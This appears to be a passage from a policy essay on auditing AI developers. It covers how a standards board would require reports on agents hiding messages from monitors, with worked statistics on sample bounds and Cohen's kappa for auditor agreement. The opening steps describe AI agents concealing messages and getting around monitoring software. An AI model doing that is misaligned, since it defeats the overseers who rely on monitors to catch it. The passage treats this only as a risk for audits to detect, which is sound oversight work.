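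2. The board asks every covered developer whether it has looked for the same behaviour, how, and what it found. "Not tested" is an acceptable answer, but it goes in the file.
3. After 60 days, the board adds an interim field to the addition for agents. Developers must report how many runs they examined, how many contained hidden messages and how they searched.
4. The interim field lapses after nine months unless the board has consulted the public and put it in the next edition.

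The details in step 3 matter. Suppose one developer finds hidden messages in 12 of 400 runs, another in none of 400 and a third in none of 20. The last two could both announce that they had found nothing. But if the runs are a random sample and the search is reliable, the one-sided 95% upper limit for zero cases in *n* runs is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 0.7% for 400 runs and 14% for 20, so the third developer's agents could be hiding messages more often than the first developer's. Any earlier audit conclusion that relied on the monitoring software would lapse, because someone has found a way around a safeguard.

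The procedure can't help if nobody notices the behaviour. Manheim and colleagues say that developers' own audits didn't test whether text-only models could carry out long plans until early 2023, when AutoGPT, a program that linked several copies of a model together, carried out such plans.

### Measuring agreement by repeating audits

The board would also have to find out whether its standard makes audits more consistent. Lane found no shared method for measuring what AI standards achieve, and recommends a comparison group that the standard doesn't affect. To create one, the board could assign pairs of auditors to the same systems before the standard became compulsory. Half of the pairs would receive the standard file, and in the other half each auditor would negotiate for information in the usual way. Auditors wouldn't see their partners' conclusions.

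Suppose the pairs with the standard file judge 100 claims, such as "the company tested the version it released":

| | B: supported | B: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 80 | 8 |
| A: not supported | 6 | 6 |

They agree on 86 claims, which sounds impressive. But A accepts 88% of the claims and B accepts 86%, so they would often agree even if they judged at random. The expected agreement by chance is 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.14 ≈ 0.77. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

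κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

Kappa measures how far two scorers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two scorers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on 89.4% of their decisions. If each awarded about 40% of the points, their kappa would be about 0.78. The same rate of agreement would give a lower kappa if they awarded nearly all the points, because they would then agree more often by chance. The board should therefore publish the whole table of its scorers' decisions, especially if most companies pass.

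If the pairs without the standard file agreed on only 70 of 100 claims, the gap of 16 points would have a standard error of about 6 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The real uncertainty would be larger, because claims about the same company are related. The board could also look at why the auditors disagreed. If they read the same log differently, the board should clarify the auditing standard, but if one of them never received the log, it should revise the disclosure standard.

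Auditors can agree and still be wrong, as many in Gujarat were. The board could test for this by planting known errors in practice files, such as a missing test or a changed date, and counting how many each auditor finds. Repeating the checks on a fifth of the claims in one of every five real audits would add only about 4% to the total cost of auditing, if cost is proportional to the number of claims checked.
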